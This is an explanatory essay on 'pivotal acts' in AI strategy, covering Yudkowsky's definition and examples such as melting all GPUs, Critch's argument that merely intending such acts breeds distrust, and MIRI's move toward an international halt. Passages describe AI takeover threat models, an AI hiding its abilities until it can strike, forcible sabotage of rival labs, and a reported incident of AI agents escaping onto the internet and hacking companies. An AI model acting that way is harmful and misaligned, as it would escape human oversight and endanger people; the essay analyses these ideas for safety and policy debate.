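# Pivotal acts in AI strategy and the effects of intending them

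## What is a pivotal act?

A pivotal act is an action by one agent, whether a person, an organisation or an AI system, that decisively raises the chance of a good long-run future. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It usually refers to one kind of action, in which the first group to build a very powerful AI that does what they want uses it to prevent anyone else from building one that destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and several colleagues think humanity may not survive without such an act. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that an organisation does harm just by planning one, because the plan creates distrust and fear long before anyone carries it out.

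### AGI, alignment and decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people, though its exact definition is disputed. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require a system to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which they measure with tests that psychologists use on humans. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires it to do "pretty much any cognitive task" that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, partly on the grounds that human cognition is not very general. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares avoid the term in their 2025 book because people disagree so much about its meaning, as a review in Lawfare points out. The exact threshold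 matters less to the debate over pivotal acts than what AI could do beyond it. Yudkowsky has in mind a system that its builders could scale well past human ability, until it could invent technologies that no human engineer can yet design.

An aligned AI reliably does what its developers or users intend. The fear is that a capable enough unaligned AI would pursue its own goals and kill everyone in the process. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) sets a lower standard for success than full alignment. He would accept an AGI that performs a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks even that is far beyond current methods.

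A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first explicitly defined the phrase in 2014. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that such a lead depends on the opposition, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination also requires more than destruction, so an AI that wiped out humanity and perished in the same attack would never have held a decisive strategic advantage. The usual historical comparison is the United States in 1945, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. One can reasonably doubt that example, because the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of vast territory and much of its army, and a handful of bombs might not have defeated it.

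### The definition, and why Yudkowsky guards it

In *Pivotal act*, an article written for the explanatory website Arbital and now hosted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The billion-year span excludes actions whose effects fade. His working test is whether the action "upsets the gameboard", so that the best strategy afterwards differs drastically from the best strategy before. The definition requires a positive result but puts no condition on the means, so either sabotage or a peaceful invention can qualify.

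Until November 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters, so an unaligned AI taking over the universe counted as a "pivotal event" just as a rescue did. This made it hard to answer simple questions, such as how difficult the easiest pivotal event would be, because destroying the world looks far easier than saving it. On 16 November 2021 Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, rewrote the article with Yudkowsky's agreement to match how people around them already used the word. "Pivotal" now refers only to good events. Bad ones are called "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant events" covers both.

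Yudkowsky calls the term "guarded", meaning that he expects people to stretch it and asks them not to. He worries about how research money is spent. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". A researcher wants to write about self-driving lorries and unemployment, because they can be sure of finishing a paper on that subject. To qualify, they argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step may be correct, but the paper is only one of thousands of small influences on the outcome, and the funder has paid for ordinary social science presented as saving the world. Arbital describes this as a bait and switch.

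A deck of cards can illustrate what Yudkowsky counts as pivotal. Most cards are ordinary AI systems, such as chess programs, voice assistants and stock-trading software. A few are aces, which stand for superintelligences: red aces are good for humanity and black aces are fatal. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. Ordinary cards change nothing, however many are dealt, because the research that produced them continues and will produce stronger systems. A joker that permanently removed every ace would matter enormously, though not necessarily for the better. A card that raised the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% would be pivotal even if dealing continued. Raising that share from 50% to 51% would be very welcome, but it does not count under the Arbital definition because the game stays fundamentally the same.

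That last verdict may look strange, since a utilitarian should value even one percentage point highly when the whole future is at stake. Yudkowsky does not deny this, and he concedes that nobody would need the category if one could put solid numbers on each project's effect. Since one cannot, he wants a rough test that is hard to game, and a gain of one point is very easy to claim. The comparison leaves a wide middle range undecided, such as a card that moves the odds from 50% to 70%.

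His examples narrow the gap somewhat. Potential pivotal acts include enhancing human intelligence so far that the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone alive, and using a limited AGI to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, even if only temporarily. A world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies is a borderline case. Curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market, and proving the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers) would be welcome but do not qualify, because none of them resolves the alignment problem.

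The strict definition has only partly prevented looser use. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post defending the strict sense, complains that people now apply the term to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A delay can qualify only when combined with a plan that turns the time gained into a lasting good result. For example, a six-year delay is enough if a second project would secure the future provided humanity survives those six years. Other participants would drop the term entirely. They think it artificially divides a continuous range of possible actions and encourages people to think up heroic deeds, whereas something like a nuclear power station owes most of its safety to many layers of dull precaution.

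### Melting the chips and uploading the researchers

The best-known example comes from an online conversation on 5 September 2021 between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. Ngo asked what kinds of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky answered with the task of building self-replicating, molecule-scale machines and releasing them into the open air to melt every GPU on Earth and touch nothing else. Developers train and run most large AI systems on GPUs (graphics processing units), so without them nobody could soon build a rival AGI.

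He offered the GPU example to show how much power a pivotal act requires, but said it was a poor plan. The machines would have to work throughout the complicated real world, and aligning an AI to manage that without a disaster would be needlessly hard. He told Ngo that he had another act in mind, for which an AI would be easier to align. He did not name it, but said that it was also outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that mainstream politics treats as respectable. The GPU example let him discuss the scale of a pivotal act and still tell anyone who was outraged, "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that."

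In *AGI Ruin* the phrase became "burn all GPUs", which Yudkowsky called a mild overestimate of what is necessary. He added wryly that if it were not an overestimate, it would be the smallest act that works and therefore the right answer, and he could no longer disown it. Later that month he said he had also chosen such a blunt example to be frank that acts of this kind are frightening.

The other standard example is in the Arbital article. Suppose an AI can design and build molecular machinery, but its makers have restricted it from modelling human minds in much detail. They instruct it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. They then upload about fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, so that a century of thought takes less than four days. This doesn't save the world directly, because the researchers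 still have to solve alignment and might fail. It counts as pivotal because the same fifty people would otherwise have worked at ordinary speed, racing everybody else with no time to check their work. The case differs from the paper on lorry drivers because these fifty would be the only uploads in existence.

Only the destruction of the chips is invasive, meaning that it stops other AI projects by force, sabotage or threat. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch defines "forcibly" shutting projects down as using methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or norms of public communication. His examples are hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flooding the media with AI-generated campaigns to have them closed by law, and demonstrating such powers to gain bargaining leverage. This is broader than the everyday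 meaning of force, since none of these methods need injure anyone and the media campaign could end in a legal closure.

Uploading fifty willing researchers does not destroy anyone else's property. It is less clear whether events would stay peaceful afterward, because a team that had solved alignment would still have to decide what to do about projects that had not.

### The act, the plan and the announcement

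Arguments about pivotal acts often conflate the act itself, a held intention to perform it and a stated intention to perform it. The act is the physical event, such as the chips melting or the fifty minds starting to run. It lies in the future and may never happen. A held intention is what an organisation actually plans to do, whether or not it tells anyone. This can have effects straight away, through the people the organisation hires and the way they treat outsiders, and departing staff can tell competitors about it. A stated intention is what the organisation tells others it plans to do, and it may be sincere, a bluff or a joke.

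An organisation can plan a pivotal act without saying so, or announce one that it would never carry out. Yudkowsky's remarks to Ngo are a small example, although he was speaking as a theorist and MIRI had no AGI to use. He openly disowned the idea of melting GPUs and, in the same message, mentioned a different drastic act that he did have in mind. His denial was honest, but a listener who took it to cover drastic acts in general would have been wrong.

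Critch separates the consequences of carrying out a pivotal act from the consequences of intending to, and bases most of his argument on the second. He also reports that intentions are hard to read. At gatherings of people concerned with AI risk, he had often heard someone say that a leading lab should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI. Some took it back when he pressed them, but at least a dozen others told him that shutting down rival labs by force was the only moral course. An employee of a rival lab who overheard the remark could not tell from it whether the speaker was joking.

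The distinction also limits what one can conclude from Critch's reassurance. He writes that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic do not "seem to espouse" the philosophy of pivotal acts, and that he was relieved to find the research groups he spoke to unconvinced by the argument for them. This is decent evidence about what the companies and their staff said in 2022, but weaker evidence about what any of them would do with a working AGI and a lead of a few months.

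### How the debate unfolded

People around MIRI had used the term for years before it reached a wider audience through the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of chatroom debates that MIRI published almost unedited. The discussion with Ngo on 5 September opened the main series, and Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and other alignment researchers and forecasters joined over the following weeks. Bensinger revised the Arbital definition while the transcripts were coming out. The last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, dates from conversations in November 2021 and was published on 2 March 2022.

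Critch published *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* on 19 April 2022 in response to an argument he had heard in person from dozens of people. He objected specifically to a team building AGI with the intention of shutting down all other AGI projects by force. The essay came out before *AGI Ruin*, so it cannot be a reply to it, though people sometimes read *AGI Ruin* first.

*AGI Ruin* followed on 5 June. In it, Yudkowsky listed his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone, and among them he stated publicly and bluntly that whoever first has an aligned AGI must use it for a pivotal act.

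Critch answered on 17 June with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He extended his objection from the use of force to any attempt to have a single agent bring about the whole change. He also introduced two terms. A pivotal outcome is the safer state of the world that a pivotal act is meant to produce, however people reach it. A pivotal process is a series of separate steps by many institutions that together produce such an outcome. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal was too vague to judge whether it was less frightening than his own.

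Yudkowsky has since changed his public recommendation. According to Lawfare, he and Soares propose in their 2025 book to suspend all efforts to make machines think, a policy that people could carry out without an AGI.

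## Why do some people think a pivotal act may be necessary?

Some people think a pivotal act may be necessary because even if one careful group builds an aligned AGI, its competitors' systems won't be any safer. The competitors will still have the chips, staff and reasons to continue their own projects. Someone will have to prevent them from building an unsafe AGI, and the group that already has an aligned one may be the only group that can.

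### The three-step argument

Critch wrote this reasoning out in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to develop AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually, and everyone will die.
3. Therefore the first group, once it trusts its AGI to follow instructions, should use it to build weapons that destroy the other groups' hardware.

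Critch agrees that AGI could kill everyone and that a later project would probably cause the disaster, but he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". Most of his objection rests on this change, because if the whole world is allowing the other projects to continue, governments and other institutions could stop them too.

Critch rejects the conclusion because a company with an AGI does not have to use it against its rivals. Well before that point, the company will probably have developed other capabilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted such things were possible, and those outsiders can help regulate the technology. Critch does not object to emergency shutdowns as such. He would like humanity to have devices that disable computers with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, for use against an AGI that has escaped onto the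 internet or a country that is building one recklessly. But he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build these devices.

Critch is right that the argument has a logical gap. Its premises describe what happens if nobody stops the other projects, while its conclusion is about who should stop them. The conclusion follows only if nobody else will stop them in time and the attempt is less dangerous than leaving the rivals alone. But the people he criticises may well have taken both for granted. A reader replied beneath Critch's essay that they were not committing a fallacy and were simply much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the reader added. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky were pessimistic for the same reason, and both noted that the world had not even banned gain-of-function research, which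 can make pathogens more dangerous. The missing premise is therefore a political forecast, which Critch does little to test. He mentions "many viable options" for regulation without working any of them out.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks a weak act cannot work

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky adds a deadline to the argument. GPUs are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker groups with smaller shares of the world's computing power. The largest developers could agree to hold back, but he thinks this would only delay the problem unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely, worldwide. He does not derive the two-year figure, and elsewhere in the essay the gap is six months, one year or three years. The general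 trend is easier to defend than any of these numbers, because computing has become steadily cheaper and published algorithms can't be withdrawn.

Yudkowsky argues that building only an AI too weak to hurt anyone is not enough. Like a sponge, it would be safe, but it would not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. His example of such a laboratory is Facebook AI Research, because he thought its leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety. In his view, the safe AI has to do something very large while few other groups have an AGI.

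He therefore claims that "There are no pivotal weak acts." By a weak act he means one that an AI could perform while "passively safe", or too limited to do great harm even if its goals were wrong. To be pivotal, the act must also be strong enough to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. And it must be something people cannot already do without the AI, since otherwise they should do it now.

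Yudkowsky argues that these requirements conflict. Developers cannot stop their rivals now, because the rivals do not want to be stopped and are about equally capable. To stop them, an AI would have to find and carry out plans that its makers could not have devised. It could also use such plans against its makers. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its operators maintain the conditions that prevent a meltdown.

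Training makes this harder. Developers usually improve an AI by letting it fail many times where failure does little harm, but they cannot safely fail a million times at building nanotechnology. They also would not get a thousand tries at burning all the GPUs, "because people will notice". The AI would have to learn in safe conditions and then behave well in dangerous ones it had never encountered. Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone could teach it only the useful skill, just as no one could build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

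Part of this is a report that people have searched for a weak act and failed to find one. They have kept looking, and LessWrong's list of posts on the subject includes one on pivotal acts by AIs that do mathematics and another on whether metal-eating bacteria would qualify.

The rest is an argument, and its most doubtful step is the assumption that developers fail to stop their rivals because they are not clever enough. People also fail because they lack time or staff. A million copies of an AI no smarter than a good security engineer might do something its makers could not, even if no copy understood anything they did not. Yudkowsky could answer that a million tireless engineers are not weak and would be extremely dangerous if their goals were wrong. That seems correct to me for most uses I can think of, but it makes the claim depend partly on what counts as weak. The claim is most useful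 for testing new proposals, since anyone who proposes a safe pivotal act should be able to explain where the power to carry it out comes from.

Critch quotes this passage with approval in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, but he thinks that because any act strong enough to work is dangerous, nobody should encourage a single organisation to attempt one. Yudkowsky, however, thinks that an attempt is necessary and that alignment researchers therefore need to learn how to control systems powerful enough to carry it out.

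### A key for a lock

In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one critic suggested that enthusiasm for pivotal acts comes from despair, because people who are almost certain of doom may favour anything that increases the variance of the outcome. Bensinger said that this misunderstood him. He thinks that a good future requires people to do several particular things correctly, and that some pivotal act is probably one of them. He compares it to the one key that will open a specific lock. In his view, if the choice is between performing the act and dying, it doesn't matter that sudden, decisive events are rare in history.

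Bensinger bases this on two beliefs. He believes that AGI is an invention, so it will go from not working to working at a particular time, and that general intelligence is extremely powerful once it works. If he is right, the danger will arrive suddenly and people will have to end it quickly. His critic suspected that a general taste for sudden change lay behind these views. Whether or not that is true, the argument is weaker if AI improves gradually. Many groups would then have similar systems at any given time, and early failures might cause visible damage that people survive and learn from. A single decisive act would be less necessary, and also harder to perform because nobody would have much of a lead.

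Nobody has publicly identified an act that fits the metaphor of a specific key for a specific lock. Yudkowsky disowned the plan to melt GPUs and did not disclose the act he preferred. Bensinger called melting GPUs a "toy proposal" and wanted people to search for acts that are less destructive and easier to align. He was also willing to choose a process involving many institutions if the search showed it was more likely to succeed. This is a reasonable research programme, but it is much less definite than the metaphor suggests.

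Bensinger's more practical argument is about speed. He expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build one, unless somebody completes a pivotal act or process first. He also expects careful projects to be much slower than careless ones. Each extra approval or partner uses up some of a careful project's remaining time, so the project may finish too late or skimp on safety to finish in time. Bensinger supports friendly ways of slowing the whole field today, but he objects to slowing a careful project while it is building, aligning and deploying its AGI.

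He illustrates this with COVID-19 testing. When American regulators blocked tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of tests did far more harm. In the same way, an AGI project that renounces pivotal acts may become less likely to cause a catastrophe itself while leaving humanity just as likely to suffer one.

The speed argument also creates a problem for supporters of pivotal acts. If careful projects are much slower, a careful project will probably not be the first to build AGI, yet the three-step argument starts by supposing that one is. A pivotal act needs a developer cautious enough to align its system and fast enough to finish first. Bensinger could fairly reply that this is why one should not burden such a developer further, but it also means that situations in which a pivotal act would help may be rare.

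### Could a safe AGI protect people while others continue?

Critch and Yudkowsky both accept that an unsafe AGI will probably kill everyone if the other projects continue. Another commenter on Critch's essay questioned this, and argued that if the first AGI is safe, its owners could use it to make humanity harder to kill. They could defend people directly, for example by deploying vaccines against an engineered virus. They could deter attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people, which would break far fewer norms than shutting it down in advance. They could also help rivals to trade and compromise, so that fewer conflicts arose. The leading project could use its commercial and scientific advantages to extend its lead peacefully.

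The pessimistic view holds only if attack is so much easier than defence that even a large lead does not help. The commenter granted that attackers often have the advantage by default, but pointed out that in this scenario the defender starts much stronger. Someone else had argued that an AI that cares nothing for human lives could extort an aligned AI by threatening people, whom the aligned AI might give up a great deal to protect. The commenter answered that a capable AI could commit in advance to refusing such demands or retaliating severely, which would make the threats less attractive. Good surveillance might also catch the extortionist early.

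In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines an attack in which no vaccine would arrive in time and nobody would be left to retaliate. An AI emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory and persuades somebody to mix the resulting proteins, which form microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* similarly warns that a superintelligent adversary will hide its abilities until it can strike decisively.

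These scenarios describe an attacker that no other system can match, so they don't show what would happen if a stronger, aligned AGI were already defending against it. That AGI could watch for suspicious protein orders, among many other things. But it would have to keep doing so for as long as the other projects continued, against systems that kept improving, and one failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe. I think defence could plausibly work for a while against rivals that are well behind, but it is much harder to see it working indefinitely.

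Deterrence would also require close to the power needed to burn all the GPUs, though the project would use it only if deterrence failed. To make good on a threat to shut down any dangerous AI, the leading project would need to be able to find and disable an AGI anywhere in the world. A defence so good that no later AGI could do serious damage would itself be a pivotal act under Arbital's definition. If the commenter's plan worked, the first group would not need to destroy its rivals' hardware, but it would still have changed the world's situation decisively.

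The leading project might also share its alignment method so that later AGIs would be safe. This would help rivals who want to be careful but do not know how. It would be less effective with developers who do not believe in the danger or who find that the safe method slows them down.

The commenter eventually noticed a similar weakness in the defensive plan. Even if the first AGI was safe, a less cautious project might overtake it, because safety takes time and money. The commenter did not claim to know whether the first project's lead would bring in enough revenue and research to make up for this, and nobody in the exchange offered an estimate.

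### How much time would an act buy?

Even if a strike on other projects succeeded, its effects might not last. If an AI melted every GPU and then stopped, manufacturers could make more. People who debated Critch's first essay agreed that melting the GPUs once would not be enough to count as pivotal. Somebody would also have to keep preventing the production of new chips, or use the delay to achieve something permanent.

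How long a delay has to be depends on who is working during it. A month might be plenty for Yudkowsky's fifty high-speed uploads, but ordinary researchers do only a year's work in a year. If alignment is as difficult as Yudkowsky believes, they would need a delay of many years.

Thomas Cederborg raises a different difficulty in a LessWrong post first titled *A Pivotal Act AI Might Not Buy a Lot of Time*. He considers a "Limited AI", built only to remove the pressure of competition so that its designers can take their time over a more ambitious successor. He argues that even if it removes every outside competitor, the designers may still face "internal time pressure", meaning pressure to proceed that does not come from rival projects. One can imagine causes such as a coalition that is about to fall apart or a public that wants cures now, but his argument does not depend on any particular one.

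In the discussion of the post, Cederborg described a case with very generous assumptions. Somebody called Dave launches an AI that permanently shuts down every unauthorised project and guarantees that any later AI will pursue exactly the goal its designers give it. People must nevertheless choose quickly what goal to give a much more powerful successor. Nearly all the candidates are excellent, but one has a flaw that nobody has noticed. It adds up everybody's preferences after converting them to a common scale, and it would lead to a pleasant human extinction over a few dozen generations. People might adopt this proposal in a hurry, whereas with more time somebody would find the flaw and they would drop it.

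Cederborg assumes the internal pressure, so the story shows that it could happen, not that it is likely. He also does not offer the story as a reason to refrain from pivotal acts. In it, Dave's AI saves humanity from almost certain death. He concludes that people should start now to study which goals would be good, because they may not be able to rely on a pivotal act to give them time later.

### From pivotal acts to an international halt

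The three-step argument is about what the owners of an aligned AGI should do with it, but MIRI gradually lost hope that anyone would own one. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". On 1 April 2022, less than three weeks before Critch's first essay, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke (Jakub Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*), but Yudkowsky opened it by stating that humanity was not going to solve alignment.

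By 2024 MIRI had put policy, communications and technical governance ahead of alignment research. According to its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI aims to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI concedes that this will not be easy but calls it "the most viable path". Bensinger and colleagues (2025) likewise hold in *The Problem* that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe. MIRI now says on its website that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until researchers have solved alignment.

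This large change of strategy requires less change of belief than one might expect. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that restraint by the leading developers would only delay disaster unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere. MIRI is now asking governments for a halt on roughly that scale. It still thinks somebody must prevent the creation of unaligned AGI, but it now wants states to do this, and they can begin without an aligned AGI of their own. This view is compatible with believing that a company that somehow had an aligned AGI ought to use it. MIRI still keeps an edition of *AGI Ruin* on its site with the argument about pivotal acts intact, although the phrase there is "pivotal use".

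The change brings MIRI closer to Critch in that both now look to governments to restrain AI developers, but they differ on how to bring this about. In 2022 Critch hoped that companies would persuade outsiders by demonstrating new capabilities on the way to AGI, whereas MIRI wants the companies to stop before they reach AGI.

Some of the demonstrations have since happened by accident. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a statement for the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got loose on the internet and by July were hacking other companies. In its autumn updates, MIRI links the start of a global conversation about AI to a series of such incidents and to calls for a possible slowdown from AI company chiefs and more than a thousand employees. It also says that policymakers have only recently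 become aware of the danger. This is some evidence for Critch's view that outsiders respond when they can see what AI does, though they have not yet agreed to the worldwide halt that MIRI wants.

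## How could the intention do harm before anyone acts?

Critch's central claim is that nobody can judge a pivotal act without considering the years someone spends intending it. An organisation that planned to melt the world's GPUs, for example, would first have to hire people for the purpose, keep them together and deal with other companies, perhaps for a decade. This work would affect other people even if the act never took place. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argues that these side effects might outweigh the benefit of the act or prevent it.

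To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an organisation has a 5% chance of saving humanity with a pivotal act if it plans one, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The plan then adds four percentage points. If the distrust it creates lowers humanity's chances of surviving in other ways by more than four points, the plan does net harm, even though the act itself would have been good. The side effects could also cripple the project, so that its chance of success falls back to 1% and the plan gains nothing.

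Critch and Wentworth argued about this in the comments on the first essay. Critch complained that Wentworth was analysing the act as if nothing had to lead up to it. Wentworth accepted that the intention would cause trouble, but asked whether aiming for a unilateral act would still reduce the risk of extinction more than aiming for a joint act by governments. He thought the unilateral aim made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after other players had reacted to it. But a hundredfold increase from 0.01% to 1% adds less than one percentage point, which fairly modest side effects could cancel. Neither estimated how large the side effects would be.

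### Kavka on intentions and acts

Philosophers distinguished the effects of an intention from those of the intended act long before this debate. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka imagines a nation, N, which believes that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will stop its rival from attacking. N can't safely bluff, because the rival would probably find out through leaks or espionage, so it must really intend to retaliate. But N knows that if the rival did attack, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race.

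Kavka defines such cases by four conditions. The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence. The intention would very likely prevent the offence. The threatened harm is very large, but no more than roughly equal to the harm of the offence. Finally, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat if the offence occurred. Kavka argues that it can then be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out.

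This contradicts the principle that intending to do wrong is itself wrong, which Kavka thinks most moral philosophers take for granted. The principle seems obvious because an intention usually matters only through the act it leads to. But some intentions also have what he calls "autonomous effects", which occur whether or not anyone performs the act. In particular, an intention can change what other people do.

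In Kavka's case, N's intention to retaliate is useful, although retaliating would be terrible. Critch describes the reverse, where intending a pivotal act does harm even if its supporters are right that the act would save everyone. If N's intention succeeds, it deters the attack and N never has to retaliate. But an AGI company's rivals cannot avert a pivotal act by behaving well, because the company plans to act as soon as its own AGI is ready. N also wants its rival to know what it intends, while a company planning to destroy its competitors' hardware would want to hide that plan.

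Kavka's distinction means counting the effects of intending separately, but it doesn't establish how large they are or whether they are good. Gerald Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions*, similarly treats forming an intention as a mental act that can be judged by its effects on the agent and on others. He adds that it commits the agent to beliefs and values as well as to an action. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agrees with most of Kavka's analysis but notes that forming a deterrent intention might still be wrong for independent reasons, such as being too risky. Critch's objection to planning a pivotal act is of this kind.

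### Recruits who will fight the rest of the world

Critch's account of what would happen inside such an organisation is a set of predictions. He ends his list in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* with the words "I predict", and he had no example of an AGI company that had tried this approach. The lack of examples is weak evidence that the philosophy hinders success, because a company with such a plan would have good reason to conceal it, and there were too few leading AGI companies in 2022 for a useful comparison.

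MIRI is the closest thing to a test case. It kept much of its research secret for some years, and people there discussed pivotal acts openly among themselves. Since MIRI never had an AGI, its history offers some evidence about the effects of secrecy and a strong sense of mission, but little about how competitors react to a company that could attack them.

Critch starts with hiring. A project that plans to shut down all its competitors needs people who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a "highly adversarial stance toward the rest of the world". Many good candidates will not want the job, and he expects those who take it to distrust outsiders in their everyday work too.

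Kavka describes a similar process in individuals. A good person cannot become willing to kill millions of innocent people just by deciding to. They would have to do something that changes their values, much as a lazy but ambitious student enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. Kavka also gives the example of a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent street gang and so risks one day killing somebody deliberately. An organisation can change in this way more easily than a person, because it can hire different people. Even if its founders intend to use force only once, in an emergency, the people they chose for their willingness to use it will be at work every day.

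The weak point of this argument is that someone may be willing to do one drastic thing without being hostile in general. Many soldiers would destroy an enemy's equipment if ordered to but are friendly to their neighbours. A company could also tell only a few senior people about the plan and hire everyone else for ordinary research. It would then recruit much as other companies do, but it would have to keep the plan secret from most of its staff.

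Critch adds that a chief executive should be afraid to employ people who are willing to break property laws and cross state boundaries for the greater good, because they may come to see their own employer as the obstacle to it. The executive would have to wonder whether they would "slip out with a thumb drive" and deploy an AGI against the company. An army protects itself from its soldiers with ranks and courts, but these recruits have already accepted that a good enough cause overrides the law.

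This danger exists even at a company with no plan to shut down other labs, because any of the people who told Critch in earnest that labs should shut each other down could go to work there. A company with such a plan would presumably attract more of them.

### Losing partners outside and trust inside

Critch expects that staff who distrust neighbouring institutions will be bad at collaborating with them in good faith, and that those institutions will notice and stop wanting to help. A commenter on his second essay applied this to the whole AI safety community. The commenter argued that if many of its members advocate pivotal acts, decision-makers will be less willing to trust any of them, and that the community can't influence how AGI is built without those decision-makers.

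Companies often do business with firms they distrust when it is profitable. A company with the best AI models might keep its customers and investors even if they were suspicious of its plans. It would be more likely to lose help that depends on trust, such as joint safety research.

MIRI's secrecy gives some idea of the harm. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", so most results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them. MIRI worried that open publication could speed up progress toward an unchecked superintelligence. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to concerns about publishing dangerous work. The same announcement, MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), invited software engineers to apply for jobs, so MIRI evidently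 thought it could recruit while keeping secrets.

According to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, MIRI's secrecy means that in some research areas nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried or whether it worked. But the post also calls the secrecy "understandable" and praises the staff. This reaction is milder than the alienation Critch predicts, perhaps because MIRI was hiding research results and not a plan to attack anybody.

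Critch also expects trust to break down inside the organisation. As a team grows, its members know each other less well, and people move between it and other institutions. An "us against the world" attitude becomes hard to maintain when it is no longer clear who "us" includes. A new employee who expresses an opinion that is common outside the organisation may look like someone who will defect from the plan. Colleagues become suspicious of each other, and the team becomes hard to manage.

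A shared secret might equally well hold the team together. If the team does fall apart, that mostly hurts the project. Competitors are safer when a group that meant to attack them breaks up, unless it has already built something powerful and its factions fight over it. Internal distrust is therefore a good reason for the founders to reconsider their plan, but a weaker reason for everyone else to fear it.

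The evidence from MIRI and its observers is mixed. MIRI argued for nondisclosure partly because it expected secrecy to make at least some kinds of thinking easier. Researchers who knew they would not have to publish could follow an idea without first worrying about whether it was dangerous, and so would not have "walls within their own heads". One outside commenter was sceptical about the overall effect and doubted that MIRI could develop AGI faster than DeepMind, especially if its researchers did not talk to each other.

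Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she had posted little about that time largely because she was afraid. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a training organisation with close links to MIRI. One of the people Taylor had worked for replied on LessWrong, in comments gathered under *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, that many of her claims were "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Recollections of CFAR also conflict. One person recalled that team members spent most of their time with each other and looked down on outsiders as "normies", but someone else who had been there said this matched their own experience "zero percent".

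These are a few people's memories, and they contradict each other. They make Critch's prediction believable but don't show that such distrust is typical. They also don't distinguish the effects of planning a pivotal act from those of working in a small group that believes the world is in danger.

### Staff who leave with the plan

People who leave an organisation take what they know with them, often to a competitor. Critch thinks this is one way other AGI companies would learn that somebody was prepared to violate their property boundaries. Staff there would fear for their own safety as well as their equipment, because an attack on the hardware could go wrong and injure them. Critch expects this fear to make the companies take more risks and race harder.

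Kavka also assumes that rivals can discover real intentions. N cannot bluff because its rival would discover that N did not really intend to retaliate, just as the rivals of Critch's company would discover that it did intend to attack. If intentions are as easy to discover as both writers assume, an organisation cannot fake or hide one for long.

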